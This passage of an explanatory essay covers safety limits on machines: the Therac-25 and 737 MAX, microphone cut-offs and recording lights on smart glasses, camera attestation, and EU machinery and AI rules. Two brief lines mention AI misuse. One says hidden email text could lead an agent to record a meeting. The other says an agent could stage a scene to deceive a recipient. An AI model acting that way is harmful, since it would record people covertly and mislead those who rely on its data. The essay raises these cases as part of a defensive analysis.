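Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a system of that name. JATR also criticises this reasoning, because the panel thought the MAX version differed enough to count as new. Like AECL, Boeing was reassured by an earlier machine's record although the conditions had changed.

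### The changes before the aircraft flew again

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer, but the order did not mention MCAS. Like AECL's instruction to tape the key, it relied on operators to work around a fault that nobody had explained to them. The second crash happened four months later.

The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* treats the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. The revised software:

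- compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much;
- activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high;
- never moves the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't control the nose with the column alone.

Boeing also made an alert for disagreeing sensors work on every aircraft, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The third software change is the most interesting because it defines the limit by what the pilots can still do, which is what a fixed number of degrees was supposed to protect. A fixed number has to be justified again whenever the speed range changes.

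### The two cases side by side

| | Therac-25 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Interlocks that kept the beam off unless the machine was set up safely | A maximum stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees per activation |
| What happened to it | AECL replaced much of it with software checks | Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees at low speed |
| Who relied on the machine being safe | Hospital staff and patients | Pilots, passengers and the FAA |
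| What went unexamined | Errors in software that now had to prevent overdoses | False activation with the new limit, especially when repeated |
| What a new assessment had to cover | Every hazard the interlocks had stopped, with the software assumed faulty | One wrong sensor, repeated activation, and pilots who react slowly amid other alarms |

The widened limit was probably harder to spot than the removed one. A reviewer who compared the Therac-25 with its predecessor could see that hardware was missing. A reviewer who asked whether MCAS had a limit would have heard "yes" both before and after Boeing raised it from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It would have been more useful to ask what the old limit had made unnecessary. Boeing had less need to know how fast pilots react when the limit was 0.6 degrees, but the aircraft's safety depended on their reaction time once it was 2.5.

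Both changes also came before the new models entered service, so a rule that requires reassessment only for changes to machines already in use would not have covered either one.

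## Microphone switches and recording lights: limits on sensors

The limits on the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX restricted how a machine could move or fire a beam. An agent that controls a microphone or camera can do harm without moving anything, through what it learns. Engineers can calculate a force below which a robot's push causes no pain, but no amount of listening is comparably safe, since someone can read out a card number in ten seconds. Stopping the machine afterwards doesn't undo the harm, because others may already have copies of the recording. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that workers in Kenya watched intimate scenes from users' camera glasses while reviewing material to train Meta's AI.

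The operating system usually protects the microphone with a software permission, keeping a list of programs that may use it and refusing the rest. This fails if an attacker takes over the operating system, which both keeps the list and runs the microphone. An agent can also misuse a permission it legitimately has. If its owner lets it listen for spoken instructions, hidden text in an email might get it to record a meeting, and the permission check would pass.

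One remedy is to cut off the sensor in hardware, but this doesn't suit every machine. A robot, for example, may need its scanner to avoid hitting people.

### A closed lid that cuts off the microphone

Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, a page of the company's security guide, describes a circuit that disables a laptop's microphone whenever the lid is closed. Every Mac laptop with Apple's own processor has it, and so does every Intel-based one with Apple's T2 security chip. It works as follows:

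1. A sensor detects the closed lid, for example from a magnet or the angle of the hinge. If the sensor needs calibration, Apple does this in the factory and permanently locks the sensitive settings.
2. The sensor sends a signal straight to a simple logic circuit that nobody can reprogram.
3. The circuit ignores brief flickers in the signal and may wait up to half a second, about long enough for one spoken word.
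4. It then disables either the wires that carry sound data to the main chip or an input that the microphone needs in order to work, such as its clock signal.

Apple says that no software can turn the microphone back on while the laptop's lid is closed. That includes programs with full administrator rights, the kernel at the core of the operating system, the T2 chip's own software and any other firmware. The circuit takes no input from software, so an intruder has no setting to change. Apple publishes a circuit diagram, but an owner would have to open the laptop to check that it matches.

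In October 2018, Apple said that hardware alone disconnected the microphone on all its laptops with a T2 chip (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2018). In its current guide, Apple says this only of the 13-inch T2 models, T2 models from 2019 or later, and laptops with Apple's own processors. Larger T2 laptops from 2018 still have a disconnect, but Apple no longer says that it works without software.

Apple disconnects the microphone when the laptop's lid is closed, since sound can still get through. It leaves the camera connected because the closed lid completely blocks its view.

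The disconnect offers no protection while the lid is open, which is most of the time that anyone is using the laptop. If the owner closes the lid and works on an external screen, the built-in microphone is off, but a headset or plug-in webcam can still pick up sound. So can a phone on the same desk, which an agent with access to all of its owner's devices could use instead. iPads from 2020 onwards have a similar disconnect, but it works only when the owner attaches a compatible case and closes it. A hand-operated switch would work with the lid open, but the owner would have to remember to use it.

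### A light for people who can't reach the switch

Apple's circuit protects an owner from software, but people near someone wearing camera glasses may need protection from the owner. They can't shut off the camera themselves, so they have to rely on an indicator, which shows that a sensor is on but doesn't prevent it from recording.

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front of the frame. According to Meta (2026), it blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video, and it has no off switch. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) states that the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, first sold in 2023, replaced the earlier 0.9-millimetre light with a 2-millimetre one. If both figures are diameters, the new light has about five times the area.

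The 2023 glasses also introduced a check that disables the camera if it detects something blocking the recording light. The camera stays disabled until the wearer clears the light. This combines an indicator with an interlock, since the camera is supposed to work only when people can see the warning.

In 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* reported that a hobbyist was selling modifications that let the glasses record without the light turning on. Meta replied, in a statement Gizmodo reprinted, that tampering with the light broke its terms of service. Those terms are a weak deterrent to someone who has paid to have the light disabled.

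In July 2026, Meta announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has physically damaged the light. It also said that it removes advertisements for such modifications, may ban the advertisers' accounts and takes legal action against the sellers. Until a further update in August, the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reports that independent testing found this problem fixed. The test used a covered light, so it does not establish that the July update detects every kind of physical damage.

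These repairs show an advantage of software. Meta could correct a mistake in glasses that people already owned, whereas not even Apple can reprogram its circuit. But a software fault can also weaken a check that Meta can update. Apple's task was much easier, because a lid is either open or closed and the owner wants the disconnect to work. Meta's glasses have to detect tampering by their owner, who can work on them in private. Chips that report on their owners have the same difficulty.

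### Who notices the light

A working recording light doesn't help people who don't see it or don't know what it means. Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a 2023 pair of smart glasses and published a 53-page report in September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. It worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked directly at the frame. The light on the newer Gen 2 glasses was somewhat easier to notice during video recording because it switches between off and bright instead of between dim and bright.

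Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, likewise warns in *Smart glasses* that lighting and viewing angle can make such indicators hard to see. Meta says it tested the light's brightness extensively so that people could see it in daytime. The Hamburg authority's findings are more persuasive here because it had no product to defend, although it examined the older model in most detail.

A sound would alert people who are looking elsewhere. The glasses already make a shutter sound for the wearer, but Meta considers a sound audible at a distance impractical. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has recommended audio signals or voice cues as well as bright lights, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*.

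Even a bystander who notices the recording light can only object, turn away or leave. By then the camera has already recorded them, and on a crowded train these responses may not help.

### Camera use without the light

Meta promises that the recording light will turn on when a wearer saves photos or videos to a gallery or streams. According to Meta's 2025 paper, the light stays off for AI features such as translating a menu, even though the camera also captures anyone sitting behind the menu. Hamburg's investigators confirmed that the light on the Gen 2 glasses stayed off when a wearer asked Meta AI about the surroundings.

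One exception is a "live AI" session, a continuous conversation that the wearer has to start. The light stays on throughout, according to Sunglass Hut, which sells the glasses. Another is the 2023 model, which will keep signalling every use of the camera "due to the device architecture", according to a footnote in Meta's paper. Bystanders therefore get a fuller warning from the older glasses, apparently because Meta had less choice with their hardware.

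Meta says it leaves the light off because people stop noticing a signal they see all the time. It also says it protects bystanders in other ways during AI use, such as removing key identifying information. The argument about habit is plausible, but leaving the light off during AI use means that a dark light no longer shows that the camera is off.

Some invented numbers show how large that cost could be. Suppose a wearer spends 2% of the time taking photos or videos and 6% using AI features, and bystanders notice the light half the time when it is on. If the light signals only photos and videos, the chance that the camera is in use when a bystander notices no light is

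$$\frac{0.06 + 0.02 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.02 \times 0.5} \approx 0.07.$$

The chance was 8% before the bystander looked, so seeing no light is hardly reassuring. If the light came on for every use and people still noticed it half the time, the figure would be about 4%. If Meta is right about habit and people notice a constantly blinking light only a fifth of the time, the figure would be 6.5%, still slightly lower than with the light off for AI. However, the wearer would be taking photos or videos unnoticed 1.6% of the time, up from 1%. Whether Meta's choice is better depends on how much bystanders mind an AI analysing their image compared with a person keeping it. A separate colour or pattern for AI use might inform bystanders of both uses, if they could learn the difference.

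Biometric Update points out that Meta's wording leaves out microphones and other sensors when they supply an AI service. This omission will matter more if agents watch and listen all day. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask about what they had seen or heard. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, executives had discussed leaving the light off, but the plans could change, and neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw footage. At one photo every five seconds, the glasses would take 8,640 photos in a 12-hour day. An indicator made for occasional photographs is poorly suited to such a device because it would either blink all day or leave bystanders unaware of the recording.

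### What regulators make of the light

German law bans recording devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended for filming people unnoticed. Germany's network agency sees no grounds to ban Meta's glasses because it considers the recording light a sufficient warning. *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?* (Knake, 2026) reports that the agency said it had not physically inspected the Gen 2 Wayfarer and could not yet assess the AI functions. Its judgement therefore doesn't yet cover the uses in which the light stays off.

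The Hamburg authority applied data protection law and was much stricter. It called the light only partly noticeable and considered use of the glasses lawful only in exceptional cases, according to *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026). One possible exception is a blind or partially sighted wearer who needs help finding their way. Other wearers would usually have to do more than rely on the light, such as announcing that they are recording.

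The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) puts more of the burden on manufacturers. Under it, a maker or AI provider that is legally responsible for processing the data should not depend on wearers to inform the people around them. This seems the sounder approach, because a wearer who wants to record in secret is unlikely to announce it. The dispute has also reached the courts. According to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations has sued the seller of the Ray-Ban glasses and begun proceedings against Meta.

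### Cutting off, signalling and attesting

Someone who receives sensor data remotely also has to worry about whether it is genuine. A signature from the device can help with this, but a disconnect or a light can't.

| Measure | Whom it mainly protects | Against what | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the sensor off | The owner | Software on the device, even with full control | Another device records |
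| Signalling that it is on | Bystanders | Recording without their knowledge | The wearer records anyway, or nobody notices the signal |
| Attesting where data came from | A distant recipient | Invented or altered data | Somebody stages the scene |

Suppose an insurer's agent asks a customer for a photo of a damaged car. The agent sends a random number $n$, and the customer's camera returns the picture with a signature,

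$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{image}) \,\|\, n\big),$$

where $k$ is a secret key in the camera. The checks are the same as for an attestation report, so they would expose an old photo or a dent that someone painted in later.

The camera has to sign the picture before any untrusted software can alter it. If the phone's operating system could pass an old or invented picture to the signing circuit, the signature would still be valid and the random number would still be correct. Even when a camera signs straight from the sensor, the signature doesn't show whether the camera was pointed at a car or at a screen displaying one. An agent that controls what is in front of its own camera could deceive a recipient this way.

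Attestation does not protect the person in the picture. The image may be genuine, recent and taken without their knowledge, and a valid signature makes it more useful to anyone who wants to use it against them. Proof that the glasses send images only to a protected server that deletes them, as Apple promises for its cloud service, might reassure that person. But the attestation report goes to the wearer's device, so the person photographed has no way to check it.

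## The EU Machinery Regulation: certifying machines that learn

A factory robot may need its camera to avoid hitting people. If a neural network interprets the pictures, somebody has to decide whether it does this well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets the rules for that decision. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and covers most powered machines with moving parts, from chainsaws to robot arms, but not cars, weapons or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

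The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) said the directive needed replacing because software updates could change a machine's behaviour after its sale, and because manufacturers might be unable to assess the risks of machine learning fully beforehand. An amendment of July 2026 changed how the regulation deals with AI but did not change the start date.

### How a machine reaches the market

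The regulation sets essential health and safety requirements, which mostly describe results and leave the design to the manufacturer. To sell a machine, a manufacturer does the following:

1. It assesses the risks, including foreseeable misuse and any way in which it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.
2. It removes hazards where it can, adds protection against the rest, and warns users about whatever risk remains.
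3. It checks that the machine meets the requirements. For some categories, a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved for this work, has to take part.
4. It signs a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance, attaches the CE mark and keeps the technical file for at least ten years.

Harmonised standards make the third step easier. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a machine built to one meets the requirements the standard covers.

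| Type of machine or component | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, self-evolving safety functions | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Chainsaws, devices that detect people, safety logic units | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications cover every relevant requirement and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
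| Not listed | Most industrial robots | The manufacturer |

The first decision citing standards under the new regulation was still to come in April 2026, according to draft minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026). Without suitable standards, manufacturers can't assess Part B products themselves, so the difference between the two lists may be small at first.

When a notified body has taken part, its identification number usually follows the CE mark. If a robot has a built-in learned safety system, the outside assessment covers only that system.

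### Which learning systems need an outside assessor

Part A has two entries for AI, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. Both apply to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ...". In the preamble, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

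The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but most manufacturers would train a network, freeze it and ship it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the frozen network also qualifies, because its unpredictability comes from the training and remains after the learning stops. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the argument is reasonable, because opacity and dependence on data are just as much of a problem in a frozen network.

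Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the rule better than it fits the wording, which gives some support to the other side. If every trained network is self-evolving, "self-evolving" adds nothing to "machine learning". The preamble also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network arguably meets the first condition, but it's doubtful that it meets the second, since nobody programmed its decisions in the usual sense.

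The answer matters most for systems that robot makers build themselves. A frozen vision system sold separately would probably be on the Part B list anyway, as a device that detects people. But the regulation defines a safety component as something its maker sells separately. Read literally, this could leave a frozen system that a robot maker builds into its own product outside both lists, and the maker could then assess it without an outside assessor.

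### Two robots, one learned part each

Suppose two robots pack boxes beside people. In the first, a learned planner chooses the arm's movements, while a laser scanner and a fixed safety controller stop the arm if someone comes too close. The second has no scanner, and a neural network that continues to learn slows the arm when it detects a person in the camera image.

| | Learned planner | Learned vision |
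|---|---|---|
| If the network makes a mistake | The controller can still stop the arm | The arm may hit someone at full speed |
| Does the network ensure a safety function? | No | Yes |
| Assessment of the robot | By its manufacturer | By a notified body, for the vision system |

The planner can keep learning without putting the robot in Part A, because protection doesn't depend on the planner. The robot's manufacturer still has to consider the planner in its risk assessment. If it buys the scanner and controller separately, they are Part B products, and their own manufacturers must have them assessed.

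A company that buys a vision system already assessed by a notified body doesn't need a second outside assessment just to install it. But it must examine how the system interacts with the rest of the robot, because a network that detects people in time for a slow arm to stop may detect them too late for a fast one.

Some arithmetic shows why the vision system is difficult to assess. Say people approach the arm ten times an hour, and the assessor will accept one dangerous miss in a million hours. The regulation sets no such figure; this one is borrowed from the upper limit for equipment faults at performance level d. The network may then miss at most one approach in 10 million, so $p = 10^{-7}$. If testers observe $n$ independent approaches without a miss, they can be 95% confident of meeting that target when

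$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 30 \text{ million}.$$

At ten approaches an hour, this would take about 340 years. Testing on recorded or simulated scenes is much faster, but the result is less reliable the less those scenes resemble the factory. Retraining also produces a different network, and the old test results may not apply to it.

Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to put learned software behind a fixed controller, which may be the regulation's most useful effect. They also have a reason to describe a vision system as a productivity feature, but that description won't protect workers who come to rely on the system to detect them.

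### Task, space, records and correction

The regulation has further requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These apply whether or not the learned part ensures a safety function, so they cover the first robot's planner if it keeps learning.

The control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A separate safety controller can enforce the movement space fairly easily by stopping a robot arm at a fixed boundary.

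Confining a robot to its task is harder than keeping it inside its boundary. A robot told to clear a bench could stay inside its boundary and still pour boiling water over someone's hand, and a position sensor wouldn't detect the change of task. The preamble describes machines that learn new actions within defined tasks and structured environments, which suits a packing robot much better than a general-purpose agent that takes spoken requests. A manufacturer could define the task as "helping in the workshop", but then it would have to assess the risks of everything that might foreseeably involve. A narrower task makes the safety case more credible, but it also makes the robot less versatile.

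Software-based safety systems must also allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data has to be kept for a year. The regulation doesn't specify how detailed the data must be. A camera that takes 30 one-megabyte pictures a second produces about 860 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, so manufacturers will be tempted to keep only the network's outputs. A record of "no person detected" would confirm that the network made a mistake, but an investigator would probably need the picture to find out why.

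A separate log, kept for five years, records interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. Eighteen months after an accident, an inspector could therefore still find out which version the robot was running, but perhaps not what it had decided. The regulation requires both records only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to national authorities, and it gives injured workers no right to see them.

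People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a method. An emergency stop would end a dangerous movement but wouldn't change the behaviour that caused it, so manufacturers may also need a way to restore an earlier version of the network. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.

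Some of the regulation's requirements resemble attestation. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, make that information easily accessible, and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. A signed measurement would be a natural way to do this, but the regulation doesn't require one. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A manufacturer that let the machine's main software report on itself would therefore need to explain why an intruder couldn't falsify the report.

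### When an update counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either additional guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

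Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new assessment. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. For the two packing robots, the rule might work like this:

| Change after sale | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs a planner update that its risk assessment covered | No | It planned the change |
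| The owner retrains the planner, and the scanner and controller still give enough protection | No | The robot needs no further protection |
| The owner installs a planner that handles blades, so the safety controller needs an extra light curtain | Yes | The change is unplanned, adds a hazard and alters the safety controls |
| The owner retrains the vision network, and it misses more people | Unclear | It depends on whether the robot now needs another protective device |

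In the last case, if the owner could repair the vision system by retraining it again, the robot might need no new device, and the change might not count as substantial even though it was dangerous. The ban on hazardous changes to settings should help, because it gives the manufacturer a reason to lock the network against retraining.

A planned update falls outside the definition, however large it is. Its safety depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which should cover the software updates foreseen at the time of sale. Boeing also changed its own product when it widened the MCAS limit, and it didn't update its assessment to match. A manufacturer can hardly foresee the effects of a model it hasn't trained yet, but it could state in advance what an update may alter, which limits will stay fixed and which tests each new version must pass. A general promise of "regular improvements" should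 not be enough, but the definition sets no standard for how specific the plan must be.

For new machines of the same model, the manufacturer has to keep production in line with the regulation and take account of design changes. If it puts a new network in later robots, it can't rely only on the assessment it did for the earlier ones.

### What the AI Act now adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some AI that serves as a safety component in a product. Originally, a manufacturer of a machine with such a component would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026.

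The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the act's provisions, such as the test for whether a system is high-risk, apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

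| Date | What changes for machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus takes effect, and most of the AI Act no longer applies directly |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements to apply through the Machinery Regulation |

The move was a compromise. The European Parliament had proposed transferring all the product laws in Section A, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded no support among national governments for such a radical change. The final agreement moved only machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, describes the machinery amendment as late and long disputed.

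As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treated a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product needed outside assessment. If a manufacturer can assess a frozen vision system itself, the system might also avoid the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

### Industry and trade unions disagree

The technology industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that ending double assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in its first year. This is a lobby group's upper figure, but the concern about cost is genuine because about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, agrees that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

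In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that workers' protections are now unsettled until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. In their scenario, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

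*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendments, argues instead that the protection has been moved rather than dropped. Both descriptions are partly right. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk products to August 2028, so moving machinery to Section B did not by itself cause the wait. From January 2027, the forklift's manufacturer will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements, including outside assessment if the braking system is self-evolving. But if the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly as a fallback. The decision records should exist, but the regulation would not give the driver a right to them.

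Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The omnibus revised the AI Act's definition, and its preamble says that systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance don't fulfil a safety function. A manufacturer might therefore market emergency braking as driver assistance. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, which should cover the forklift's brakes even if they are marketed that way.

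### The missing standards

Until the Machinery Regulation has harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use those developed for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The AI Act standards have also been delayed, and the omnibus cites that delay as a reason for postponing the act's requirements.

Functional safety is the discipline behind the failure rates and two-channel designs used for robots, and its usual methods suit a relay or a short program better than a trained network. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI systems, is meant to address this gap. Such a specification could give manufacturers and notified bodies a common way to argue that a learned safety function is good enough. Following it would not create a legal presumption of compliance, though, unless its contents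 became a harmonised standard that the Commission cited.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. The Commission's guide to the regulation won't settle the details yet either, since it exists only as draft chapters that may change, according to IBF Solutions. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable standard, the Commission can write common specifications. A separate proposal to amend the rules on these specifications was still under negotiation in March, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

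Better standards could loosen the requirement for outside assessment. A high-risk category belongs in Part A if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. If neither problem remained and the accident record was good, the Commission could move learned safety functions to Part B, where manufacturers that followed the standards could assess their own systems. National governments supply accident data for these decisions every five years (Machinery Expert Group, 2025). That is slow for networks that may change every month, but a government can raise a concern about a category at any time, and the Commission must then assess it immediately.
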